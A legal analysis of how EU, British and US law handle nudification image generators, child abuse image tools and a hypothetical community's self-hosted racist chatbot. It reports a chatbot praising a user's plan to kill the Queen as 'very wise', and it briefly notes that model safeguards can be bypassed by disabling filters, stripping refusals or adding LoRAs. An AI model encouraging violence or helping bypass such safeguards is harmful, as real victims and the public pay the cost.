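A dedicated nudify service is the simplest case because its purpose is to make the forbidden images. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) reports that a user of such a service needs only an email address and an ordinary portrait of the victim, and that the first few images are free.

A general-purpose image editor falls under the ban only if it meets two conditions. Its design, training or features must make forbidden images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and it must lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and correct misuse. The law therefore works more like a safety standard for general-purpose systems. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's negotiators, spoke of "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the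 European Parliament's *AI Act*, which is accurate for dedicated apps.

The recitals give examples of safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. An open-weight developer can do the first two before release but cannot detect abuse on other people's computers. The recitals allow for this, since measures must be reasonable for the particular system. If someone gets around the measures, what the provider must do depends partly on how it released the system, for example as open source. In April, the German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch (2026) warned that a ban could have unintended effects on open-source AI and asked lawmakers to limit it to systems without adequate safeguards, which the final wording largely does.

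Safeguards must also match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The provider has to consider foreseeable ways around them that need no "significant technical modification", a phrase the regulation does not define. Switching off a separate filter would hardly count as significant, so an open-weight developer that relied on a filter alone would risk non-compliance. Retraining a model on thousands of pornographic pictures probably would count. A LoRA add-on falls between the two, because its maker does the technical work once and everyone else can load it with a few clicks. If regulators judge by the ordinary user's effort, a developer may have to consider add-ons that others have already published.

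### Providers, deployers and exemptions

The AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. That definition excludes anyone using a system for a personal, nonprofessional activity, and Article 2 repeats the exemption for individuals whose use is "purely personal".

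The AI Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law.

The Act generally exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licenses, but not systems that fall under Article 5. Paul Weiss' *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices* makes the same point and adds that the exemption for research, testing and development still applies. A developer can therefore test whether an image model will generate nude images of people before releasing it, but releasing the model under an open-source license such as Apache does not exempt it from the ban.

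Other rules in the Act cover general-purpose models rather than the systems people build with them. Commission guidelines from July 2025 apply the term to models that took more than 10²³ computing operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video (EU Reporter, 2025). Providers of these models must meet documentation and copyright requirements, with some relief for open-source releases. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

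The example community would fall far below that threshold. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. By that estimate, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold of one third is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the model on 10 million tokens of sermons and sample conversations would take the programmer about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 1/500,000 of the threshold.

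This calculation doesn't exempt anyone from the nudification ban, which applies to systems. A person who adds a small LoRA to an image model and offers the result as a nudify app is the provider of that app, however little computing power the training took.

### From the developer to the home user

The original developer of an open-weight image model could argue that the ban does not apply to it because it has published only a file of weights and has not placed a system on the market. Under the Act, a model is a component that becomes a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. But the ban refers to a system's "training", and the recitals list data cleaning and refusal training as safeguards. Only the people who train a model can provide these, so lawmakers evidently expected developers to do so. A developer that also offers a demo or a ready-to-run program has supplied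 a system, so it could not rely on this argument.

If someone else removes the refusals and publishes the altered version as a working program, that person may become the provider of a new system. The original developer is in a good legal position if removing the refusals took real technical work, but in a weaker one if anyone could do it with a published script.

Suppose a group runs an image model on a shared server and tells members they can use it to undress classmates. The administrator supplies the system directly to its first users, which probably counts as putting it into service. Unlike placing a system on the market, putting one into service does not require a commercial activity, so it may not matter that the group charges nothing. The administrator could argue that the server has no name or trademark, but that argument would weaken if the group gave the server a login page and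 a name.

The exemption for personal use would probably not help him either. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that a similar exemption in data protection law did not cover someone who published information about other people on a public website. A password-protected server is less public, but running a service for hundreds of people is hard to describe as purely personal.

Someone who uses an existing model privately and shows nobody the result has the best claim to the exemption for purely personal activity. Sharing the picture would make it harder to call the activity purely personal. The Act does not treat the private user as a deployer, so Stanciuc (2026) describes the ban too broadly in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* by writing that it covers anyone who uses an app to make these images.

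The law is less clear if the person builds the system. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, and the exemption in Article 2 mentions only deployers. Read literally, the Act might therefore treat a hobbyist who built a private nudifier as a provider. A court might hesitate to expose the hobbyist to a €35 million fine while exempting someone who downloaded the same tool. An authority would also have to learn about the system before it could enforce the ban.

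Other laws apply at home regardless of the AI Act. EU countries must punish making and possessing child sexual abuse material, with limited exceptions, though EU law has no general equivalent of the British offense of possessing a tool made to generate it. For images of adults, a 2024 directive gives EU countries until June 2027 to criminalize making a sexual deepfake and then publishing it without consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. Countries may also punish someone who makes a picture and never shares it, but the directive doesn't require this.

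### The dispute over hubs

Stan reports the objection that the ban will not address the real problem because the tools are available upstream on Hugging Face, where most of the leading image editors in the AI Forensics audit would undress a person in an image on request. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) likewise urged the EU to extend the ban to the misuse of open-weight models and to "gateway" sites that link to nudifiers.

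Whether the ban covers a hub is open to dispute. A hub's lawyers would argue that the uploader is the provider. Under the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository is its provider. Article 5 forbids placing a system on the market, which means its first release there, but does not mention continued distribution by others. The AI Act also keeps the Digital Services Act's protection for companies that host other people's content.

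The case for treating Hugging Face as a provider is stronger for its Spaces than for the weights it stores. A Space is a complete system with an interface, and Hugging Face supplies the machines that run it, displays it under its own brand and ranks it against others. A regulator could argue that this makes the company a provider along with the Space's creator. The argument is still difficult, because Hugging Face usually does not develop the Space or ask anyone else to. The company would not be liable as a deployer, since its purpose is not to make nude images. It would be a provider if it built a demo itself and published it without safeguards.

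Even if a hub is only a host, the ban can affect it indirectly. The Digital Services Act defines illegal content to include information connected with an illegal activity, so a hub can receive a notice about a Space that breaks Article 5, like the one the Berlin data protection commissioner sent about DeepSeek's app. A host that knows about illegal content and does not act quickly can lose its protection from liability. Product safety authorities can also order a website to remove content in serious cases where nothing else works. These powers are easier to use against a public Space than against a file of weights that has many lawful uses.

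The Commission does not appear to have answered the objection about hubs directly. On the day the ban began to apply, it sent formal questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about how nudification apps reach people through their services. None of the four is a model hub. It also published draft guidelines on the ban, open for comment until January 8, 2027. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the earlier guidelines on prohibited practices do not cover the new bans. The final version of the new guidelines could clarify a hub's role, but such guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice makes the final decision on how the ban is interpreted.

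Authorities have many easier targets in the meantime. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found nine of the biggest nudifier sites still online on the ban's first day. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that the leading sites drew over 38 million visits in October, including more than 6 million from the EU, and that the only one that seemed to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law. A first-day check cannot show how well the ban will work once authorities start issuing fines, but the Estonian example is consistent with the earlier cases, in which companies within a regulator's reach were more likely to comply.

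### Racist text and the requirement of publicity

Article 5 has no equivalent ban on a language model that teaches contempt. Its ban on social scoring could apply if the example community's app rated real people by their supposed worth and those ratings led others to treat them unfairly. The Act also requires the provider of a public chatbot to make sure users know they are talking to a machine. Neither rule stops the app from teaching that some people are born inferior.

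Criminal law limits the doctrine itself. A 2008 EU framework decision requires every member country to punish people who intentionally and publicly incite violence or hatred against a group defined by race, color, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. This includes distributing texts or pictures to the public. Countries may limit the offense to conduct that is threatening, abusive or insulting, or that is likely to disturb public order, so the same sermon can be legal in one country and criminal in another. Each country must also be able to prosecute people who commit the offense while on its territory, wherever the material is hosted, so using a server abroad doesn't necessarily prevent prosecution.

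Germany's law is broader. Section 130 of its criminal code covers inciting hatred against racial groups, religious groups and other "sections of the population", as well as attacking people's human dignity through insults or malicious contempt. In 2020, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne overturned the acquittal of a man whose website described women as inferior, second-class human beings. The court held that section 130 can protect women as a group. The example community teaches something close to what the website said, so a doctrine that is lawful elsewhere could be a crime if members published it in Germany.

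German law treats private generation differently. Section 130 punishes people who disseminate hateful content or make it available to the public, but it punishes those who produce or store such content only if they intend to distribute it or help someone else do so. A member who asks the model for a sermon and reads it alone has not committed this offense, but if he generates the same sermon for a leaflet, he may commit it before he prints any copies.

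The legal position of the programmer who passes the model to other members is less certain. Prosecutors could argue that he has distributed hateful content, since German law includes content on data storage devices. But nobody can read a sermon in the weights without running the model, which can also produce harmless text. If he also shared his training data and it contained the group's writings, prosecutors could more easily use that data as evidence.

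The group server raises the question of how private a group must be for sharing within it not to count as dissemination. In 2024, the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt refused to open a trial against police officers who had exchanged racist and Nazi material in private chat groups, because it did not consider this dissemination. A group of a few hundred members is much harder to treat as a closed circle, especially if they do not know one another and the group keeps admitting new people.

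A public app carries the most legal risk. Because anyone can open the app and ask, a court could well find that the group makes the material available to the public, even if the group objects that the model writes each answer for one person. The group would also have difficulty claiming that the model's words were an accident, because it trained the model to produce them and German criminal law generally treats people as acting intentionally if they foresee a result and accept it.

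A company that hosts the app doesn't have to search for illegal answers, because the Digital Services Act rules out a general duty to monitor. But the company can no longer claim it didn't know once it receives a notice that makes the illegality clear without detailed legal analysis. Shultz and colleagues criticize this system because it sets no fixed deadline for removal, depends on victims to find the material, and places its strongest duties on only the largest platforms. Reporting is even harder with a chatbot, because the next user may get a different answer. A screenshot helps, but the company may need to prompt the app to tell whether the problem is one bad reply or the app's purpose.

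If the doctrine is lawful in the relevant countries, a notice has no legal basis. Outsiders are unlikely to see and report answers from the group's server, and a model on a member's laptop has no host to notify.

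## The British tool offense and United States v. Anderegg

Only criminal law can punish a person for what they do alone with a model. In April 2026 Britain enacted an offense of possessing an AI tool made for creating child sexual abuse images, but it was not yet in force in late August. That August, an American appeals court held that the Constitution protected a man's private possession of obscene AI-generated images of children who did not exist. Neither country bans keeping a racist model at home, and the police would have little chance of finding one.

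### Britain's offense of possessing a tool

Possessing an indecent image of a child was already a crime in Britain, even if the image was computer-generated. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends the law to the tools for making such images. It prohibits making or adapting a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images, and it prohibits possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing. A "thing" can be a program, information in electronic form or a service. The offense therefore covers a file of model weights, a LoRA add-on or a website that runs either. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

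Section 72 covers England and Wales. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says the offense will also apply in Scotland and Northern Ireland. The offense covers acts by British nationals abroad as well.

To convict someone of possession, prosecutors must show that he had the tool and that someone had made or adapted it to make such images. They don't have to show that he made any images or planned to. He has a defense if he can prove that he neither knew what the tool was nor had cause to suspect. He also has a defense if someone sent him the tool unasked and he did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Neither defense is available to a person charged with making or adapting a tool, but prosecutors must then prove what the tool was for. Other defenses cover people investigating crime, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the British communications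 regulator.

The Act is more lenient toward hubs and hosting companies. A company that stores its users' files commits no offense if it did not know about the tool when a user uploaded it and promptly removes it on finding out. But if a company or club does commit the offense, any manager who agreed to it or knowingly let it happen is guilty too.

The Act became law on April 29, 2026, but the government is bringing it into force in stages. A copy of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* dated August 25 still marked section 72 as prospective, so prosecutors could not yet use it. Measures on fake intimate images took effect earlier, on June 29, according to the law firm DWF's guide for police forces, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). They include an offense, set out in *Purported intimate image generators*, of making, adapting or supplying a tool for creating such images. The offense's title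 refers only to making and supplying, so a person who only possesses such a tool would apparently not commit it.

### Why general-purpose models fall outside the offense

The words "made or adapted" separate specialized tools from general ones. People have used Stable Diffusion to generate illegal images of children, but its developers made it to draw almost anything, so simply having a copy is not an offense under section 72. A LoRA trained on abuse images is made to produce more of them, and its owner can be guilty even if he never runs it.

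Prosecutors can look for evidence of purpose in the training data, the file's name, its sample images and the way its maker advertised it. A model fine-tuned for adult pornography would be a harder case. It may depict children when asked, but its maker could say he never intended this. If the owner does use it to make such an image, he commits the older offense of making an indecent image, whether or not the model itself is illegal.

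The British offense is nearly the reverse of the European Union's ban, which can apply to a general-purpose image model that lacks adequate safeguards but mostly exempts people who use a model privately. The British offense applies inside the home, regardless of the model's safeguards. Its purpose test protects millions of people who have a general model for lawful reasons, but it also leaves out a general model that someone intends to misuse. That gap is tolerable for sexual abuse images of children because possessing the images is itself a crime. A purpose test for political text would not have a possession offense to fall back on.

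### Terrorist manuals and hate programs

Section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect or possess information likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Jonathan Hall, a barrister, independently reviews the country's terrorism laws and reports on them to Parliament. Hall (2025), in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, argues that section 58 would cover a model specially adapted to give advice on planning attacks. The model itself would count as useful information, even though a user has to prompt it to get instructions.

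Hall expected prosecutors to have trouble proving that a person possessed the entire model, because people usually access models over the internet. Self-hosting largely removes that problem, since the whole model is on the owner's disk.

Hall concluded that terrorism law leaves a private conversation with a chatbot "entirely unrestricted" unless it amounts to preparing an attack or leaves the user with instructional material. Publishing a statement that encourages terrorism is an offense, but a person alone with a chatbot publishes nothing to anyone else. In the best-known example, Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot girlfriend that he intended to kill the Queen, and it called this "very wise". He took a crossbow to Windsor Castle to kill her, and a court sentenced him to nine years for treason in 2023. Hall knew of no other case, in Britain or elsewhere, in which a chatbot seemed to have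 discussed planning an attack.

Hall considered a new offense aimed at the people who build such chatbots. The model was a 1990 law on hacking tools, which punishes anyone who makes, adapts or supplies a program intending it for use in computer crime. Hall saw two problems with a version for terrorism:

- Only a narrow range of text counts as illegal encouragement of terrorism, so prosecutors would struggle to prove that somebody had designed a program to produce it.
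- An offense based on intent alone could catch a satirist experimenting with a chatbot. It could also catch the developer of a general model, who knows that someone among millions of users will misuse it.

Hall therefore preferred an offense of making a program "specifically designed to stir up hatred on the grounds of race, religion or sexuality". This would cover most terrorist propaganda without labeling the program's maker a terrorist. Hall admitted there was little evidence of a current need for the offense, and that the makers might be hard to identify or live abroad. But it could guard against a future danger to lonely and susceptible people, including children, and would make clear to technology companies that such chatbots should not be available to the public.

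In *Response to the 2023 annual report*, Mahmood (2025), as home secretary, wrote that her department was already considering how to legislate against these risks and agreed "to include your recommendation in this work", but she did not promise a bill. In March 2026 the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Online Safety Act 2.0* (2026) noted that the possession offense then before Parliament covered only child abuse image generators, and section 72 kept that limit.

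There is good reason to treat the two kinds of tool differently, because the offense on image generators follows from a ban on possessing the images, and British law has no such ban on racist text. The Public Order Act 1986 punishes people who stir up racial hatred by publishing or distributing threatening, abusive or insulting material, or who possess such material with a view to distributing it. A man may write a racist sermon and keep it in a drawer, but if a hate-program offense covered private possession, he could go to prison for owning a program that writes the same sermon. Supporters of such an offense could reply that a chatbot, unlike a notebook, can answer and flatter its user, as Chail's did. That is a stronger reason to act against people who supply such programs than to punish those who use them.

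### How a message on Instagram exposed Anderegg

Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, ran an image generator on his own laptop, much as the example community would run its language model. According to the appeals court's opinion, published as Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), prosecutors allege that he installed Stable Diffusion and added components that let it depict genitals. They allege that he then wrote prompts for realistic sexual images of young children, and negative prompts to exclude adults. The Independent reported that investigators found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on his devices, many depicting child sexual abuse.

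Investigators found Anderegg through his Instagram messages, not through anything detected on his laptop. In October 2023 Meta, which owns Instagram, reported a user to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation. The user had sent apparently AI-generated sexual images of children to a minor's account and had explained in the messages how he made them with Stable Diffusion. Investigators linked the account to Anderegg, got a warrant and searched his home.

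Prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, transferring them to a child under 16, and possessing them. In 2025 Judge James Peterson, of the federal trial court in western Wisconsin, dismissed the possession charge and kept the other three. The government appealed, and on August 25, 2026, the Seventh Circuit unanimously agreed with Peterson.

### Why the possession charge failed

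The government conceded that the images did not depict any actual child. The concession mattered because four earlier Supreme Court decisions distinguish pictures of real children from pictures of invented ones. They also distinguish obscene material, roughly meaning sexual material that is patently offensive and has no serious value, from other sexual material.

| Decision | What the law punished | Ruling |
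|---|---|---|
| *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) | Keeping obscene films at home | Unconstitutional |
| *New York v. Ferber* (1982) | Selling sexual films of real children | Constitutional, even if the films are not obscene |
| *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) | Keeping sexual pictures of real children at home | Constitutional |
| *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) | Making, sharing or possessing realistic sexual images of invented children, obscene or not | Unconstitutional |

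Anderegg's case fell between them, because he had obscene images of invented children at home. He relied on *Stanley*, in which the Supreme Court wrote that the government has "no business" telling people what they may read or watch alone at home. Prosecutors answered that the computer and the software had crossed state lines, and that *Stanley* protected only images of adults. The Seventh Circuit rejected both arguments. Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and the decision had depended on where he kept them, not on what they showed.

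The government also argued for treating the images like pictures of real children. It said offenders could use them to groom victims, viewing them might make abuse seem normal, and a ban would help shrink the market for real material. Finally, it said prosecutors could no longer easily prove which pictures showed a real child. The Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002. The Court had left room for better evidence that such images lead to abuse, but the Seventh Circuit found that the government had merely repeated its old claims. The judges looked at some of the research themselves and called the results inconclusive.

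The judges seemed uncomfortable with the outcome. They admitted to "some misgivings" about applying a 2002 decision to modern image generators, but lower courts must follow the Supreme Court. Two of the three judges added a separate opinion asking the Supreme Court for guidance. They pointed out that a major training dataset had contained hundreds of images of real abuse. Demand for AI images might therefore affect demand for real ones, which would bring the case closer to *Osborne*.

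The ruling offers limited protection. PACT, a child-protection group, describes it in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* as covering images that do not depict a particular child. An altered photo of a real classmate involves a real victim, and the Supreme Court has never extended *Stanley* to such pictures. The ruling also binds federal courts in only three states. Above all, Anderegg still faces the other three charges, including production. Anyone who generates an image has arguably produced it, so a prosecutor may be able to charge a private user with producing an image that the user has a right to keep. The Seventh Circuit did not decide whether that would be constitutional.

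*7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026), a September post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, called *United States v. Anderegg* likely to end up at the Supreme Court.

### Illiberal political models and the First Amendment

Political speech has stronger protection than obscenity, which Americans may keep at home but have no right to sell. The leading case on political extremism, *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), came two months after *Stanley*. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio, had invited a television crew to film a rally where he spoke of possible revenge against the government. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence for political ends. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction and set a test that still applies. The government may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to incite imminent lawless action and the speech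 is likely to produce it.

A model that teaches that some people are born inferior meets no part of that test, because it advocates no crime. Even a model that called for a race war someday would probably be lawful, since "someday" is not imminent. The 2002 decision on invented images rests on the same principle, and the Seventh Circuit quoted its statement that a "mere tendency" to encourage unlawful acts does not justify a ban. American law does allow punishment for serious threats against people and for discrimination in jobs or housing, but those rules apply to what members do with the model's advice, not to the doctrine.

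*Brandenburg* assumes a human speaker with an intention. A chatbot has no rights of its own, and nobody knows exactly what it will write next. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal trial judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. But *Stanley* also recognized a right to receive information and ideas, which belongs to the reader. A court could also see the model as the example community's way of publishing its beliefs, because the community chose the sermons and trained the model to repeat their message.

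It is less certain whether publishing the weights is itself speech. The main precedent for software began in the 1990s, when American export rules required Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, to get a license before publishing an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held 2–1 that source code is a form of expression, because programmers read it to exchange ideas, and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The decision is therefore influential but not binding.

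The reasoning in *Bernstein* applies poorly to weights, because people can read source code but learn almost nothing by looking at billions of numbers. Courts have also allowed the government to regulate what code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted the program's unlocking function. The government could use the same reasoning to defend a law against publishing weights that help people break into computers.

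A law against publishing racist weights would target the ideas the model conveys, and American courts almost never allow the government to single out an opinion. The community could also compare its file to a compressed film, which is unreadable without a player but still conveys a message. Whatever courts decide about weights in general, a ban that depends on a model's political values would be among the hardest to defend.

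### Searching for private models

A law can apply to someone the police never find. Anderegg came to their attention because he sent images through Instagram. If he had kept them on his laptop, Meta would have had nothing to report. Hall made the same point about terrorism, that people might develop small models offline, where the authorities would be less likely to detect them.

Most detection depends on companies that carry or store people's files. American companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material when they learn of it, but the law does not require them to look for it. One defendant, Adam Blocker, whom Dropbox had reported for storing such material, argued that Dropbox's cooperation with the national clearinghouse turned a private company's check into a government search. The Seventh Circuit was skeptical, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *7th Circuit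 Cases for May and June* (2026). In Britain, Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced tougher duties for sites and apps in November. None of this helps detect a file that never leaves a laptop, and companies have no similar duty to report lawful racist text.

The police can also examine a device directly. British officers at ports and airports may question travelers without suspicion to find out whether they are involved in terrorism, and refusing to give up a phone's PIN is an offense. Hall counted 2,737 such examinations across the United Kingdom in 2023, down from about 60,000 in 2012. In one, officers at Luton Airport found extreme right-wing terrorist material on a passenger's phone. The 2026 Act also lets border officers make someone unlock a device if they reasonably suspect it contains child sexual abuse material.

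These powers have limits even when officers have the right phone. Hall warned that some phones now store a terabyte of data, which is hard to search within the six hours the law allows for an examination. A model adds a further difficulty, because officers can't see any doctrine by opening a file of weights, so somebody has to run the model and ask it the right questions.

To find private models without a lead, a government would have to scan everyone's computers. The simplest method, matching files against a list of known models, would find only exact copies. A more effective scanner would have to read people's prompts or the model's answers, so it would collect their questions about health, marriage and politics. It would also collect the questions of historians and former extremists who have good reasons to discuss hateful ideas. People who knew about the scanner would ask less. That is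 a serious harm to accept in order to find a few hundred believers. In the United States, a search also normally requires evidence of a crime, and believing a lawful doctrine is not evidence of one.

Private material more often turns up by accident. The police who found Stanley's films were looking for evidence of illegal gambling. Police could find a model the same way, while searching for weapons or after arresting a member for assault.

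Supporters of tool offenses can reply that the law doesn't need to catch everyone. Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. That likelihood is close to zero for a member who reads sermons on a laptop, but much higher for the programmer and the administrator, because hundreds of people know what they did. Any of those people could fall out with the group and give the police a name, the chat logs and the training data. The British rule on managers would let prosecutors charge the organizers of a club that shared an illegal image generator, as well as the member whose computer held it. The law also influences companies with no loyalty to the group, such as a host that receives a report.

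Arresting an organizer has limited effect, though. The model still works without him, and other members can copy it. Some will take the trial as proof that the authorities fear their beliefs. Rare prosecutions also let officials choose whom to pursue, which is dangerous when the offense concerns opinions. Deterrence is a good argument for the ban on tools for making abuse images, where the conduct is plainly criminal and organizers supply many users, but it doesn't apply to a doctrine that the law permits.

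### The example community under British and American law

Suppose the community lives in Britain and ranks people by ancestry. Members commit no offense by reading the model's answers at home. Section 72 does not apply to a text model whose answers encourage contempt, and section 58 would apply only if the programmer had adapted the model to help with attacks or if a member kept instructions it generated.

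The group server is riskier because the Public Order Act covers distribution to "a section of the public", and a group of a few hundred members that keeps recruiting might qualify. Prosecutors would also have to show that the sermons were threatening, abusive or insulting, and that the group intended to stir up racial hatred or was likely to. A calm, pseudo-scientific tone would help the defense. A doctrine based on intelligence or temperament would also help, because the Act defines racial hatred by color, race, nationality, and ethnic or national origins.

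The same law would apply to the public app, with less room to argue about who counts as the public. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026 intimate image abuse and AI risks* reports that the 2026 Act also created an offense of developing or offering chatbots that generate certain prohibited content, and gave ministers a power to regulate illegal AI-generated content. Hall had warned in March that the power, as then drafted, was wide enough to create new crimes. Both measures concern prohibited or illegal content, so a lawful doctrine should fall outside them. According to the *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*, the Act also extends the law on racially and religiously aggravated offenses to hostility based on disability, sex, sexual orientation and transgender identity. This change matters if a member harasses or attacks someone, but not if he only believes the model's output.

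Hall's proposal would change the programmer's position most. The programmer trained the model specifically to teach the doctrine, so he could not claim to have built a general tool. His best defense would be that the model teaches hierarchy, not hatred, but a jury might not believe him. Other members' guilt would depend on whether Parliament covered people who obtain such a program or only those who make and supply it.

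In the United States, the community could use its model in all three settings without breaking the criminal law. *Stanley* protects even obscene material kept at home, and the sermons are not obscene. *Brandenburg* protects the server and the app as long as nobody uses them to incite imminent crime. Congress could not simply copy Hall's proposal, which would punish people for the opinions in their program's output. A developer could still sue over a license, though with difficulty, and an app store could still refuse the app.

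The legal position would change if the app generated a message urging a user to attack a particular neighbor that night. Prosecutors could charge the user if he acted on the message. To convict the programmer of incitement, they would have to prove that he intended the model to produce such a message, and he could answer that he had trained it only on sermons that reject violence.
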